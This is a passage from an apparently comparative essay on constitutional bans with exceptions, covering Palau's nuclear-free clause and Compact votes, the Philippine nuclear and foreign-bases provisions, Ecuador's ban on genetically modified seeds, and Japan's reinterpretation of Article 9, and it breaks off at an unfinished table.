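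A group of Palauan women filed the lawsuit again on 31 August. In Palau's matrilineal society women elders choose the chiefs, and they saw the deal as a sell-out. In the following week people fired shots over one plaintiff's house and cut the power lines to another's. On the night of 7 September a firebomb exploded outside the home of the leading plaintiff, Gabriela Ngirmang, and a masked man shot dead Bedor Bins, the father of another plaintiff and of a lawyer in the first case. The women withdrew their suit on 9 September. Judge Robert Hefner recorded signs of intimidation through violence.

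Butler and colleagues visited in January 1988 and were blunter. They concluded that the withdrawal was involuntary, that the rule of law had broken down, and that there was evidence of government complicity, including police who failed to act. They said the chief justice's reversal had damaged the court's appearance of independence, but not that the threats had swayed him.

An assassin killed President Haruo Remeliik in 1985, and President Salii died by suicide in August 1988. *Micronesia in Review* (1990) describes the assassination as still unsolved, so the killing is weak evidence about the Compact dispute.

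### Why amending the rule was easier than meeting it

The women reopened their case in 1988 with help from lawyers in New York. The court finally had to decide whether the vote of 4 August 1987 had changed the constitution, which depended on how two amendment rules interacted.

| Route | Who can start it | What it takes from voters |
|---|---|---|
| Exception (Article XIII, section 6) | Not specified | Three quarters of the votes cast, on the specific question |
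| General amendment (Article XIV) | A convention, a petition by a quarter of registered voters, or three quarters of the members of each house | A majority of votes, and a majority in three quarters of the states, at the next general election |
| Amendment to fit the Compact (Article XV, section 11) | Not specified | The same majorities, with no date set; the amendment lapses when the inconsistency ends |

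The special rule for the Compact requires the same majorities of voters as the general rule, but it does not specify how an amendment must be proposed or when the vote must take place. The government argued that it could therefore skip the general rule's requirements on both points. It conceded that it had not followed Article XIV, which would have required approval by three quarters of each house and a wait for the general election.

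Judge Hefner held in April 1988 that the special rule operates within the general one, so the amendment was void. The appeal judges agreed in August, but disagreed with him about whether the Compact conflicted with the constitution. Hefner had found no inconsistency, since voters could always approve nuclear substances by three quarters, and without an inconsistency the special rule could never apply. The appeal judges called a 75% vote "well nigh impossible" and found that the two documents did conflict. Slocum read this as leaving the government free to use the special rule at any time, but the next attempt came on general election day in 1992. Read together, the two rules make the special one slightly stricter than the general one, because it adds an expiry condition.

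Supporters of the Compact could avoid needing three quarters of the voters by first amending the constitution. They could propose the amendment with signatures from a quarter of registered voters, a little over 2,900 people on the 1992 roll, instead of a three-quarters vote in each house. At the next general election, held every four years, the amendment needed a majority of the votes overall and a majority in 12 of the 16 states. The Compact itself then needed only a simple majority of voters and two thirds of each house. In 1992 the amendment won 5,882 of 9,430 valid votes, fewer than the 7,073 it would have needed under the three-quarters rule.

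The two routes also differ in how easily opponents can block them. A quarter of the voters, plus one, can block an exception wherever they live. Blocking an amendment takes half the votes or a lead in five states, so a minority spread evenly across the country cannot do it. A ban is only as strong as the easiest way to change it, and the three-quarters rule did not apply to amendments. The framers could have required three quarters for any amendment to the nuclear provisions, much as Lithuania requires a referendum to change its constitution's chapter on amendment. Instead, they included a rule for amendments to fit the Compact. That weakens the complaint that the 1992 vote abused a loophole, since anyone who read the constitution in 1980 could see the route.

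The easier route was still slow, because a president who could neither change the treaty nor win three quarters of the vote had to wait for an election. In October 1991 Palau asked the US to separate the nuclear provision from the rest of the Compact and cut the military term from 50 years to 15. According to the United Nations paper, the US answered that the nuclear provision was integral to the Compact and that nothing could change.

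American law also made shortcuts risky. Under *48 USC 1951*, the Compact could take effect only after a vote by "the requisite percentage" under Palau's constitution, and only if the approval was "free from any legal challenge". A single lawsuit could therefore delay the treaty, even without a court order.

### What the 1992 amendment exempted

The amendment is now section 14A of Article XIII. It lifts both three-quarters requirements for votes to approve the Compact and its subsidiary agreements, and for as long as those agreements are in force. Later changes to the Compact are also exempt, but only if they are consistent with the constitution. An agreement giving the US a new right to store nuclear weapons would probably still need three-quarters approval.

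The exemption's opening words give the conflict over section 324 as its reason, but it covers the whole Compact, including the sections on other countries' forces that the court had also found to need a three-quarters vote.

The three-quarters rule still applies to everything else, including a nuclear power plant, a dump for its waste, or a treaty that let some other country keep nuclear weapons in Palau. The amendment lasts only while the inconsistency does, so the full ban would return without a vote if the Compact ended or the US gave up its nuclear transit rights. The amendment also leaves in place Article XIII, section 7, which forbids the government to expropriate land for the benefit of a foreign entity. In 1986 the court had warned that this prohibition could one day force Palau to breach either the Compact or the constitution.

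In 1993 the legislature approved the Compact again by a two-thirds majority and called the eighth referendum on it. Four women then sued to block it. Chief Justice Arthur Ngiraklsong (1994) rejected their case in *Wong v Nakamura*. According to the U.S. Code, the Compact took effect on 1 October 1994.

### Resistance or obstruction

Admirers of the ban describe a small people holding out against a superpower. An observer writing for Cultural Survival found voters who saw the three-quarters rule as a version of the Palauan custom of deciding by consensus. On this account, a 66% vote meant that the community had not agreed. Almost all the pressure came from the side that wanted the Compact, and opponents had a fraction of its money. They objected not only to weapons but also to the loss of scarce land and the length of the military term.

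Critics of the ban can cite the same numbers. In February 1986, 1,957 No votes were enough to defeat 5,079 Yes votes. The Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia had their new status by the end of that year and joined the United Nations in 1991, while Palau remained the last trust territory. A rule adopted in 1980 denied voters in the following decade a status most of them wanted, and its defenders were asking for a quarter of the electorate to decide for everyone.

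How freely that majority voted matters to both accounts. The August 1987 results deserve the least weight because they came amid threats and unpaid wages. But the Compact also won 67.1% in 1984, before the furloughs, and 68.4% in 1993. In the 1994 case, the plaintiffs claimed that repeated votes and economic pressure from the US amounted to coercion, but their lawyer conceded that this could not be proved. Ngiraklsong found no evidence that anyone had voted Yes because of the alleged coercion. That settles the legal claim, though a court would struggle to measure how free a territory is to refuse the government that pays most of its bills.

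It is much less clear whether the majority wanted nuclear ships. Voters answered the nuclear question separately only once, in 1983, and support was nine points lower than for the Compact itself. Later ballots combined the two, so people could vote Yes mainly because they wanted self-government and American money.

The delay changed the treaty. The first Compact would have admitted some nuclear substances, but by 1986 the US had promised not to store or use nuclear weapons in Palau. The constitution of the Federated States of Micronesia also bans harmful substances, but there the national government can approve an exception on its own. Its Compact came into force in 1986 and, according to the United Nations paper, allows the storage of nuclear weapons. By the time Palau's voters lost the three-quarters rule for this one treaty, the rule had already led to better terms.

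## Exceptions written into the ban in the Philippines and Ecuador

Palau's constitution allowed exceptions to its nuclear ban only if three quarters of the voters approved. The constitutions of the Philippines (1987) and Ecuador (2008) let politicians depart from their bans when the national interest requires it. Ecuador's specifies who decides this and how, but the Philippine one does not.

### What the Philippine drafters meant

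Article II, section 8 of the *1987 Constitution of the Republic of the Philippines* (IMOA, 1987) commits the country, "consistent with the national interest", to "a policy of freedom from nuclear weapons in its territory". President Corazon Aquino appointed the commission that wrote the constitution in 1986, after the fall of Ferdinand Marcos. At the time, the United States ran two of its largest overseas bases in the Philippines, Clark and Subic Bay, under an agreement that would expire in 1991. More than 50,000 people had signed a letter asking the commission for nuclear-free provisions.

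On 18 September Blas Ople, a member of the commission, asked whether the draft would rule out using battlefield nuclear weapons against an invasion the country could not otherwise stop. Adolfo Azcuna, the clause's main author, answered that the committee did not want a rigid position and was looking for more flexible wording in case the national interest was threatened, according to the commission's journal in the Supreme Court E-Library (1986).

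Christian Monsod presented the new wording the next day. In the transcript, Supreme Court E-Library's *R.C.C. No. 87* (1986), he said that the executive and the legislature would define the national interest, and that it included defence and security. His text allowed for considerations "solely" of national interest, but the committee dropped "solely" after Felicitas Aquino, another member, objected that it made self-interest the only reason for the policy. Azcuna said the policy was "not a 100 percent rule", but he still insisted that any deviation from it needed a strict justification in the national interest.

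Azcuna said the policy was against admitting ships that carried nuclear weapons, although the government would decide case by case. A ship that could carry such weapons but had left them elsewhere would be welcome. Wilfrido Villacorta asked what would happen if the United States refused to remove weapons from its bases, and whether the provision would then be meaningless. Azcuna replied that the Philippines could negotiate, go to the International Court of Justice, or treat the bases as an exception because of its treaty commitments. The commission approved the clause by 26 votes to none.

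The vote was unanimous largely because the provision was vague. Members who wanted no nuclear weapons at all and members who wanted to keep the American alliance could both vote for it. Azcuna's strict test appears only in the transcript.

### Why the courts have not enforced it

Azcuna also told the commission that the clause needed no statute to implement it, but Serafin Guingona, a co-sponsor, had said that morning that it was a policy and not immediately implementable. The Supreme Court has since taken Guingona's view of most of Article II. In *Tañada v. Angara*, a 1997 case on joining the World Trade Organization, it held that the article's principles guide judges and legislators but are not ready for enforcement through the courts.

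The Court relied partly on the article's title, "Declaration of Principles and State Policies", and was also reluctant to make policy itself. A judge cannot tell from a broad aim when the government has done too little, and section 8, like Lithuania's ban, gives no citizen a personal right. The best-known exception, *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), fits this reasoning. The Court let a group of children sue over logging licences under section 16 of the same article, which gives the people a right to a balanced and healthful ecology.

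A statute could have filled the gap, and in June 1988 the Philippine Senate voted 19 to 3 for a bill to ban the storage and transit of nuclear weapons, but the House of Representatives never passed it. Plaintiffs can still argue that an official has gravely abused his or her discretion, a ground on which the constitution lets the Supreme Court review any branch of government. They would have to prove that the weapons were there and that admitting them could not serve the national interest.

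### The separate rule on foreign bases

Article XVIII, section 25 of the Philippine constitution, which removed the American bases, allowed foreign bases, troops or facilities after the bases agreement expired in 1991 only under a treaty. Two thirds of the Senate, or 16 of 24 members, had to approve the treaty, and the other state had to recognise it as a treaty. Congress could also require a referendum.

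President Aquino's government negotiated a treaty to keep Subic Bay for another ten years. On 16 September 1991 the Senate rejected it, with 11 senators in favour and 12 against. The last American forces left Subic in November 1992. Section 25 made the bases unlawful unless the Senate acted, so supporters of the bases had to win enough votes, but section 8 has no effect until someone shows that a weapon is present.

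Later governments brought American forces back in stages. In 1999 the Philippine Senate approved the Visiting Forces Agreement, which sets the terms on which US troops visit for exercises. Opponents argued in *Bayan v. Zamora* (2000) that the United States had not recognised it as a treaty because the US Senate had never voted on it. The Philippine Supreme Court held that it was enough for the American government to accept the agreement as binding. The opponents had also invoked the nuclear clause, but the court decided the case under section 25.

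The Enhanced Defense Cooperation Agreement of 2014 went further. It lets US forces build on and use parts of Philippine bases and store equipment there. The Philippine government signed it as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote. Rene Saguisag and Wigberto Tañada, two of the twelve senators who had voted down the 1991 treaty, were among those who sued. In *Saguisag v. Ochoa*, reproduced in Lawyerly's *Saguisag v. Executive Secretary Ochoa* (2016), the Court upheld the agreement. The majority reasoned that section 25 governs the initial entry of foreign forces, which the Senate had already approved, and that the president could settle the details of their presence without the Senate. Justice Marvic Leonen dissented, writing that the section is "not a mere gateway" through which foreign troops can enter and then carry out any activity (quoted in Project Jurisprudence's *Leonen's dissent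 re treaty vs. executive agreement*, 2019). Leonen had the stronger argument on this point, because a Senate that approves visits for exercises has not obviously approved years of construction and storage.

The agreement excludes nuclear weapons from the equipment that US forces may store, according to Ang Kaalaman's case digest, *Saguisag vs Ochoa Jr* (2016). This is the clearest practical effect of section 8, since American negotiators accepted in writing a limit they had refused in 1976. But the exclusion does not cover what visiting ships or aircraft carry. Philippine officials may enter the sites, subject to operational safety and security needs.

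The Court did give the nuclear clause some weight. According to Jur.ph's *Case Summary (G.R. No. 212426)*, the judges listed the ban among the constitutional limits on the president's power over foreign affairs. The petitioners raised nuclear weapons again when they asked for a rehearing, but the Court found no new arguments and denied the request, according to its resolution in the Supreme Court E-Library.

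### Neither confirm nor deny

The United States has also long refused to confirm or deny that a particular ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons, which makes a ban harder to enforce. The policy keeps adversaries uncertain and spares host governments from having to accept or refuse the weapons openly. But it also prevents a government with a ban from learning whether weapons are present from the United States, the only party that knows.

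Edmundo Garcia warned the commission about this in 1986 and asked for a system of verification. Monsod agreed in principle, but the text does not provide for one. Garcia recalled that Marcos, when asked the same question in power, had answered that nobody had consulted the government, so "as far as we are concerned there are no nuclear weapons". Historians using a partly declassified Pentagon study have since concluded that the US stored nuclear weapons in the Philippines from 1957 to 1977.

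Azcuna had cited Japan as proof that a host country could make American ships leave their nuclear weapons behind. Villacorta rightly doubted that the ships did so. In 1960, Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi and President Dwight Eisenhower secretly agreed that Washington's new duty to consult Japan about major changes in US equipment would not cover nuclear weapons in transit, which had been passing through Japan since 1953 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Japan's government could then tell voters that no nuclear weapons had come, since Washington had not consulted it about any.

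New Zealand's 1987 statute puts the burden on the visitor, since the prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons. American warships stopped coming for three decades, until the prime minister cleared one in 2016 based on New Zealand's own assessment. In the Philippines, the government has to find evidence of a violation itself. In February 2021 President Rodrigo Duterte threatened to end the Visiting Forces Agreement if he got "hard information" that the Americans had brought nuclear arms into the country (Carpio, 2021, *Nuclear weapons and the VFA*), but he had no such evidence. Antonio Carpio, a former Supreme Court justice, interpreted the constitutional clause as expressly prohibiting the storage of nuclear weapons.

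The problem is smaller than it was in 1991. Days after that year's Senate vote, President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships and attack submarines, so a visiting destroyer today almost certainly carries none. The problem could grow again, because the US Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, due by 2034.

The Philippines has also joined two treaties that overlap with its constitutional ban, the Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The second forbids members to allow the stationing of nuclear weapons, with no exception for the national interest. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Philippines* rated the country compliant on every count in 2022, while noting that it kept its American security guarantee. Outsiders cannot search American submarines, so the rating can mean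 only that no breach is known.

### Nuclear power and calls for change

Section 8 does not restrict nuclear power. Monsod told the commission that the text covered only weapons, not nuclear plants or nuclear medicine. Mrs Aquino's government had just shelved the finished but unfuelled plant at Bataan, which Marcos had ordered, but this was an ordinary policy decision that a later president could reverse. In September 2025 Marcos's son, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., signed the Philippine National Nuclear Energy Safety Act, which needed no constitutional amendment and sets up an independent regulator to license and inspect nuclear facilities.

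Some critics want the weapons clause removed. Soon after the *Saguisag* ruling, the Philippine Daily Inquirer column *SC made right call on Edca* urged revising the clause, arguing that China might put nuclear missiles on its artificial islands in the South China Sea. But the constitution is hard to amend, and there was little reason to try. A president who believed the country needed American nuclear weapons could invoke the national interest without changing the text.

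### Ecuador's Article 401

Article 401 of Ecuador's constitution allows genetically modified crops and seeds into the country only in exceptional cases, when the president has justified them as necessary to the national interest and the National Assembly has approved. The article sets no special majority for that vote, so the exception is much easier to obtain than an amendment. The ban covers seeds and crops but not food or animal feed, and Ecuador imports genetically modified soya for its livestock.

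No president is known to have used the procedure. Rafael Correa, whose party had dominated the convention that wrote the constitution, called the ban a mistake in 2012, but he used ordinary legislation when he wanted to admit modified seeds for research. The assembly passed a new seed law in 2017, and shortly before leaving office Correa sent it back with a partial veto that rewrote its Article 56 to allow modified seeds and crops for research only, according to GRAIN, an organisation that campaigns for small farmers. The law was published in June as the *Ley Orgánica de Agrobiodiversidad, Semillas y Fomento de la Agricultura Sustentable* (Registro Oficial, 2017). Inf'OGM, a French news service critical of modified crops, observed that the confused legal situation reassured neither opponents of the technology nor scientists who wanted to study it.

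Farmers' organisations and others challenged the law, and in 2022 the Constitutional Court struck down Article 56. The university study *Los transgénicos en la Constitución y en la legislación del Ecuador* explains that the law had let in modified seeds without following the special procedure. Article 401 requires the consent of the president and the assembly. Both had taken part in making the law, but neither had declared a national interest in admitting the seeds. The judges could rule on the absence of a reasoned declaration and a vote on it, without deciding whether research on modified crops was good for Ecuador.

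In June 2019, the environmental group Acción Ecológica sued over provisions of the environmental code that regulate the risks of modern biotechnology, arguing that rules for managing modified organisms were a way of letting them in. The president's lawyers defended a looser reading of the ban, replying that the constitution prohibits only organisms that harm health or ecosystems. On that view, a regulator who found a seed harmless could admit it without the approval of the president and assembly. More than six years after the suit was filed, Corte Constitucional del Ecuador's *Sentencia 27-19-IN/25* (2025) upheld the code, but only because the court read the provisions as not covering seeds and crops, which remain banned.

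Ecuador has weakened its ban in how it classifies seeds and how it enforces the rule. In September 2023 the agriculture ministry issued a guide to seeds developed by "precision" breeding, a term that usually refers to gene editing. Acción Ecológica complained to the court about the guide. If officials can classify an edited seed as not transgenic, its developer doesn't need an exception. Enforcement has also depended on lawsuits. After modified soya turned up in Los Ríos province, a judge in Quevedo ruled against the state in January 2019, and the agriculture ministry appealed, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Ecuador Ruling 158* (2022).

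The larger attempt to change the constitution failed in November 2025, when about three fifths of voters rejected each of two proposals by President Daniel Noboa. One would have lifted the constitution's ban on foreign military bases, which has no exception and which, the Lowy Institute notes, had led to the closure of the American base at Manta in 2009. The other would have called a convention to write a new constitution, which could have dropped Article 401.

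### Which exception is easier to police

Ecuador's exception is easier for a court to enforce because the court can check whether the required steps took place. In the Philippines, a court would have to review the government's judgement on defence, using evidence that only the United States holds. The exception in section 8 can also be used without any public record, since nobody has to announce it, give reasons for it or put it to a vote.

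The two Philippine clauses make a better comparison, because the same commission wrote both and the same alliance has tested them. Section 25, which requires a treaty and a Senate vote, ended the bases in 1991 and has led to two Supreme Court cases against governments. Section 8 has produced one line in a defence agreement. But *Saguisag* shows that a government can weaken a procedure by presenting each new step as the implementation of an old approval. In Ecuador, Correa had no earlier declaration under Article 401 to rely on. An exception clause can guard against the reuse of old approvals by limiting each one to a stated activity and period.

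Part of the difference comes from the technology. Anyone with a cheap test kit can identify most modified soya in a field, but nobody can inspect a foreign warship without permission. A data centre where a company is training an AI model is more like the warship. Ecuador's procedure would be much less effective if the government could grow the crop in secret.

Requiring a procedure for exceptions does not make them rare either. An Ecuadorian president with a majority in the assembly could lawfully admit genetically modified maize next month. Presidents have probably held back so far because they would have to defend the decision in public, and the ban is popular with farmers' and indigenous organisations.

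## How Japan's Article 9 was reinterpreted

The Philippine and Ecuadorian constitutions provide exceptions that politicians can use. Japan's constitution bans armed forces without exception, yet Japan has destroyers, fighter jets and long-range missiles. Its governments made this possible by reinterpreting Article 9 in a series of steps between 1950 and 2022. Article 9 restricts military force in general rather than one technology, but it provides the longest record of what happens to an entrenched ban when the government is its main interpreter.

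### The text and the amendment rule

In the first of Article 9's two paragraphs, the Japanese people "forever renounce war as a sovereign right of the nation" and give up force as a way to settle international disputes (*The Constitution of Japan*, 1946, official translation on Japanese Law Translation). Under the second, Japan will never maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential", and the state has no "right of belligerency". Japanese governments have taken that right to mean the special rights of a country at war, such as occupying enemy territory.

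American officials under General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the Allied occupation, drafted the constitution in early 1946. MacArthur wanted to demilitarise and democratise Japan, goals that many Japanese shared, according to The Diplomat (2022). While the Diet, Japan's parliament, was debating the draft, a committee under Hitoshi Ashida added the phrase "in order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" to the start of Article 9's second paragraph. Some lawyers infer from this that Japan may keep any forces not meant for aggression, but no government has adopted that reading.

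A reinterpretation needs only the cabinet's agreement, but Article 96 requires two thirds of all members of each house to propose an amendment. That is currently 310 of 465 members in the House of Representatives and 166 of 248 in the House of Councillors. A majority of the votes cast in a referendum must then approve the amendment. The Diet has never sent voters an amendment, and until 2007 it had no law on how to hold the referendum. *Chapter 9. Amendments* notes that politicians discussed lowering the threshold in the Diet under Shinzo Abe, prime minister from 2012 to 2020. That change would also have needed two thirds of both houses, and Abe dropped it in 2013 after even some supporters of revision objected.

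### From police reserve to Self-Defense Forces

The Japanese government at first read Article 9 strictly. In June 1946 Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida told the Diet that the article's first paragraph did not directly deny a right of self-defence, but that the second ruled out even defensive war because it left Japan with no forces and no right of belligerency.

In 1950 the Korean War drew American troops out of Japan, and MacArthur had Yoshida's government set up a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. The reserve became the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) in 1954. Gilliam (2011), in *Work Towards a (New) Definition of Peace Constitutions*, records that many Japanese already saw the reserve as a step away from pacifism.

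The government had to explain why these units were not "war potential". In 1952 Yoshida's cabinet defined the term as forces able to fight a modern war, which the reserve supposedly could not do. That definition would have failed as soon as the troops received modern weapons. In December 1954 the cabinet of Ichiro Hatoyama replaced it. The cabinet reasoned that every state may defend itself and that repelling an attack is different from settling a dispute by force, so Japan may keep the forces it needs to repel an attack. Later governments settled on the formula that Japan may have the minimum force necessary for self-defence, and that only force beyond that minimum is "war potential".

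This formula made the article flexible, because the minimum depends on what an attacker could do. As neighbours acquire better weapons, Japan may arm itself more heavily without any change in the doctrine. Governments did set some fixed limits, declaring that Japan could not own intercontinental ballistic missiles, long-range strategic bombers or attack aircraft carriers, since those weapons serve mainly to destroy other countries.

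### The Sunagawa ruling

Article 81 gives the Supreme Court the power to decide whether any law or official act is constitutional. The Court has used that power on Article 9 in only one important case, according to an article published by the FCCJ, Tokyo's foreign correspondents' club.

In July 1957, people protesting the extension of an American air base at Sunagawa, west of central Tokyo, entered the base. Prosecutors charged seven of them under a special law protecting US facilities. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in March 1959, holding that the American troops were "war potential" forbidden by Article 9 and that the special law was therefore void. The prosecutors appealed directly to the Supreme Court, which overturned the acquittals that December.

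In its *Judgment upon case of the so-called "SUNAKAWA CASE"*, the Supreme Court of Japan found that nothing in Article 9 denies Japan's inherent right of self-defence, and that the constitution's pacifism "was never intended to mean defenselessness or nonresistance". It read "war potential" as forces that Japan itself commands, so the ban did not cover American troops. It also held that the security treaty with the United States was so political that courts should leave it to the cabinet, the Diet and ultimately the voters, unless it was "obviously unconstitutional and void".

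If the treaty was outside the Court's reach, the judges had no need to say that stationing American troops was consistent with the constitution, but they did. They declined to say whether Article 9's second paragraph bans Japanese forces kept for self-defence, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question since. American cables found in 2008 show that Chief Justice Kotaro Tanaka had discussed the pending case with the US ambassador.

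Lower courts have been more willing to find violations of Article 9, but their rulings have had no lasting effect. In 1973 the Sapporo District Court ruled that the SDF were unconstitutional, in a suit by residents of Naganuma, on the northern island of Hokkaido, against a missile site. A higher court reversed the ruling, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ended the case on the ground that the residents no longer had a legal interest in it. In 2008 the Nagoya High Court found that the air force had violated Article 9 by flying foreign troops into Baghdad, but the citizens who had sued still lost because the flights had not infringed their own rights. A plaintiff under Lithuania's weapons ban would face the same difficulty of showing a personal legal stake.

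Japan's Supreme Court left the interpretation of Article 9 to the politicians whom the article was supposed to restrain. Palau's judges faced a similar choice in 1986 and used the drafting history to decide for themselves what their country's nuclear ban meant.

### The Cabinet Legislation Bureau and the 1972 view

In practice, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, a small office of government lawyers, interpreted Article 9. The Bureau checks every government bill before the cabinet approves it and advises ministers on what the constitution allows. Its director-general also used to answer questions in the Diet, where opposition members asked about one hypothetical case after another. Each answer went on the record, which made it awkward for the next government to contradict.

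No law obliges the courts or the cabinet to follow the Bureau. Its influence came from the consistency of its answers and from the way its director-general was appointed. The cabinet chooses the director-general, but for decades it customarily promoted the deputy, who had spent years defending the existing interpretation. Yamamoto (2017), in *Interpretation of the Pacifist Article of the Constitution*, asks whether the Bureau's reading of Article 9 had become a new source of constitutional law.

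The most important of these interpretations concerned collective self-defence, the right under international law to help another country that is under attack. On 14 October 1972 the government gave an upper-house committee a paper on the subject. Citing the constitution's preamble, which refers to a right to live in peace, and Article 13, which protects "life, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness", the government argued that Article 9 cannot stop Japan from doing what is necessary to survive. It reasoned that Japan may therefore use force when a foreign armed attack threatens to overturn the people's rights, but only to the minimum extent needed. It concluded that the constitution does not permit collective self-defence, because the attack in that case is on another country.

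Japan had this right under international law, but for 42 years its government's official position was that the constitution forbade Japan to use it.

### The change of 2013 and the cabinet decision of 2014

Abe wanted Japan to be able to fight alongside the United States. In August 2013 the cabinet broke with custom and made Ichiro Komatsu head of the Bureau. Komatsu was a diplomat who had never worked there and who favoured allowing collective self-defence. The previous head, Tsuneyuki Yamamoto, moved to the Supreme Court and told reporters on arriving that allowing it by reinterpretation would be very difficult. Tsuji's *Article 9 and the History of Japan's Judiciary* discusses the 2013 change of head alongside the cabinet's announcement of the new interpretation in 2014.

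The appointment removed the official most likely to object, but it is harder to show that it determined the result. Komatsu fell ill and left office in May 2014, before the decision. His deputy, Yusuke Yokobatake, a career Bureau lawyer, succeeded him and accepted the change. Abe's advisory panel had recommended a much wider reading based on Ashida's phrase, under which the constitution would not restrict self-defence of any kind. Abe rejected this reading as inconsistent with the government's past position. The old interpretation therefore still limited how far the new one could go, even after the cabinet had replaced the official in charge of defending it.

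The new reading appears in the Cabinet of Japan's *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation to Ensure Japan's Survival* (2014), dated 1 July. The cabinet kept the reasoning of 1972 up to its last step, and then argued that the facts had changed. Because of shifts in power, advances in technology and weapons of mass destruction, an attack on another country could now threaten Japan's survival too. Japan may use force if all three of these conditions hold:

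1. Someone has attacked Japan, or has attacked a country with close ties to Japan in a way that endangers Japan's own survival and clearly threatens to overturn its people's basic rights.
2. Japan has no other suitable way to repel the attack and protect its people.
3. Japan uses only the minimum force necessary.

Only the first condition was new in substance, since earlier governments had required an attack on Japan itself. Defenders of the decision say that the 1972 paper referred to a foreign armed attack without stating its target. Critics answer that the paper went on to reject collective self-defence explicitly, so a reading that permits it cannot apply the same logic. The critics' interpretation is stronger. If the same premise can support opposite conclusions depending on how the government assesses the world, it does little to limit the government.

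The cabinet relaxed other rules in the same document. Until then, Japan had supplied foreign forces only in "rear areas" or "non-combat areas". It could now supply them anywhere except where fighting was under way, and would have to stop if fighting reached the place. Japanese peacekeepers could also use their weapons to rescue others under attack some distance away.

Komeito, the smaller party in Abe's coalition, had bargained over the wording. Its *Pacifist principles preserved* (2014) told supporters that force remained a last resort for Japan's own defence and that the policy was still exclusively defensive. *Cabinet Decision Fails as an Interpretation, Gets a Score of 0*, a constitutional scholar's article for Asia Research News, was much more critical, but pointed out that the cabinet had only written down the interpretation behind its future bills. The Diet still had to pass them,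 and the Supreme Court could still strike them down. By the article's count, the Court had only ever declared eight legal provisions unconstitutional, which suggests that it was unlikely to do so.

### The laws of 2015 and strikes on enemy bases

The government sent its bills to the Diet on 15 May 2015, and the Diet passed them on 19 September after more than 200 hours of debate, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan's Security Policy* (2026). In June, all three constitutional scholars who testified before a lower-house commission called the bills unconstitutional, including the one Abe's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had invited. Two former heads of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau also testified against the bills, and large crowds protested outside the Diet. The bills still passed because the coalition had a majority in both houses, which is all an ordinary law needs.

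The laws call the new case a "survival-threatening situation". The government must in principle get the Diet's approval before using force in one. Citizens challenged the laws in more than twenty lawsuits across the country, but no court struck them down. No government is known to have declared such a situation, and the cabinet has wide discretion to decide what counts as one. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Diet that a Chinese attack on Taiwan involving warships could qualify, which set off a long dispute with Beijing.

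In December 2022 Fumio Kishida's cabinet decided that Japan would acquire "counterstrike" weapons that could hit missile bases on enemy territory. The government did not present this as a new interpretation. In 1956 Hatoyama's cabinet had told the Diet that the constitution could not require Japan to sit and wait for destruction, and that attacking missile bases would be lawful if there was no other defence. For 66 years governments had held that such attacks could be lawful but chosen not to buy the weapons for them. Kishida's cabinet reversed that choice, and Japan later ordered up to 400 American Tomahawk cruise missiles.

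The 2022 strategy applies the three conditions of 2014 to counterstrikes, so Japan could in theory hit targets in a country that had attacked only the United States, if that attack endangered Japan's survival. Neither Hatoyama's cabinet in 1956 nor the Bureau in 1972 had approved such a strike. Each step could be defended as a modest extension of the last, but together they moved the government's interpretation a long way from Yoshida's statement of 1946.

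### What the article has still prevented

Some scholars conclude that the second paragraph of Article 9, which bans armed forces, no longer has any effect. Martin, in *How and Why Japan Should Amend its War-Renouncing Article 9*, argues that by any objective measure the ban no longer describes Japan, and that keeping it in the text weakens respect for the whole constitution. Martin would delete the second paragraph but keep a strict limit on the use of force. Passchier (2017) likewise describes a growing tension between the article's original plan and Japan's existing institutions.

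Limits on using the forces have held up better. The SDF have not killed anyone in combat since they were founded in 1954. Japan sent no troops to the Vietnam War, while South Korea, also an American ally, sent more than 300,000 in total. In the Gulf War of 1991, Japan paid about $13 billion and sent minesweepers only after the ceasefire. The roughly 600 soldiers it sent to southern Iraq in 2004 worked on water supplies and reconstruction while troops from other countries guarded them.

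Japan's military restraint had causes other than Article 9. Most Japanese voters wanted to stay out of foreign wars, and leaders from Yoshida on were content to let the United States bear the cost of defence, for which the article gave them a respectable excuse. Gilliam argues that the constitution had a pacifying effect on policy, but does not separate this from the effect of public opinion.

The article's effect is clearest where a government wanted to do more and could not. In 1990 Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu proposed a law to send the SDF to support the coalition against Iraq, but it failed in the Diet, largely because of doubts about whether it was constitutional. The law that passed in 1992 allowed only peacekeeping, and only with the consent of the warring parties. The panel recommended the full right of collective self-defence, but Abe had to settle for a limited form.

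Article 9 has also affected the legal status of the Self-Defense Forces. The Diplomat (2015) explains that they are still essentially a police force in law. Police may do only what the law specifically authorises, whereas most armies may do anything the laws of war do not forbid. Japan also has no military courts, because Article 76 of the constitution bars special tribunals.

The 2026 Iran war was another test. In 2015 Abe had named the mining of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of Japan's oil passes, as a possible survival-threatening situation. The strait in effect closed after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, and President Trump pressed allies to send warships. According to a Kyodo report carried by the Thai news site RYT9, Japan's three conditions for a mission were a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, a channel of communication with Tehran,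 and less danger in the strait. On 16 June, after a peace deal, the defence minister said that the government had still not decided whether to send the SDF (AFP's *Japan undecided on sending military to Hormuz* (2026)).

Japan might well have waited for a ceasefire even without Article 9, since European states with no such clause were also planning only a defensive mission after the fighting. This weakens the evidence that the article held Japan back. But Japan also waited for a ceasefire in 1991, long before Abe widened the rules, which suggests that the habit continued after the interpretation changed.

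### Nuclear weapons and the three principles

Successive Japanese governments have said that Article 9 does not ban all nuclear weapons. They reason that if Japan may have the minimum force necessary for self-defence, a nuclear weapon small enough to stay within that minimum would be lawful. Nobusuke Kishi took this view as prime minister in 1957. Yokobatake, as head of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, repeated it to an upper-house committee in March 2016, and the cabinet then confirmed it in writing.

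The barriers are elsewhere, and none of them has constitutional rank.

| Barrier | Legal form | How Japan could lift it |
|---|---|---|
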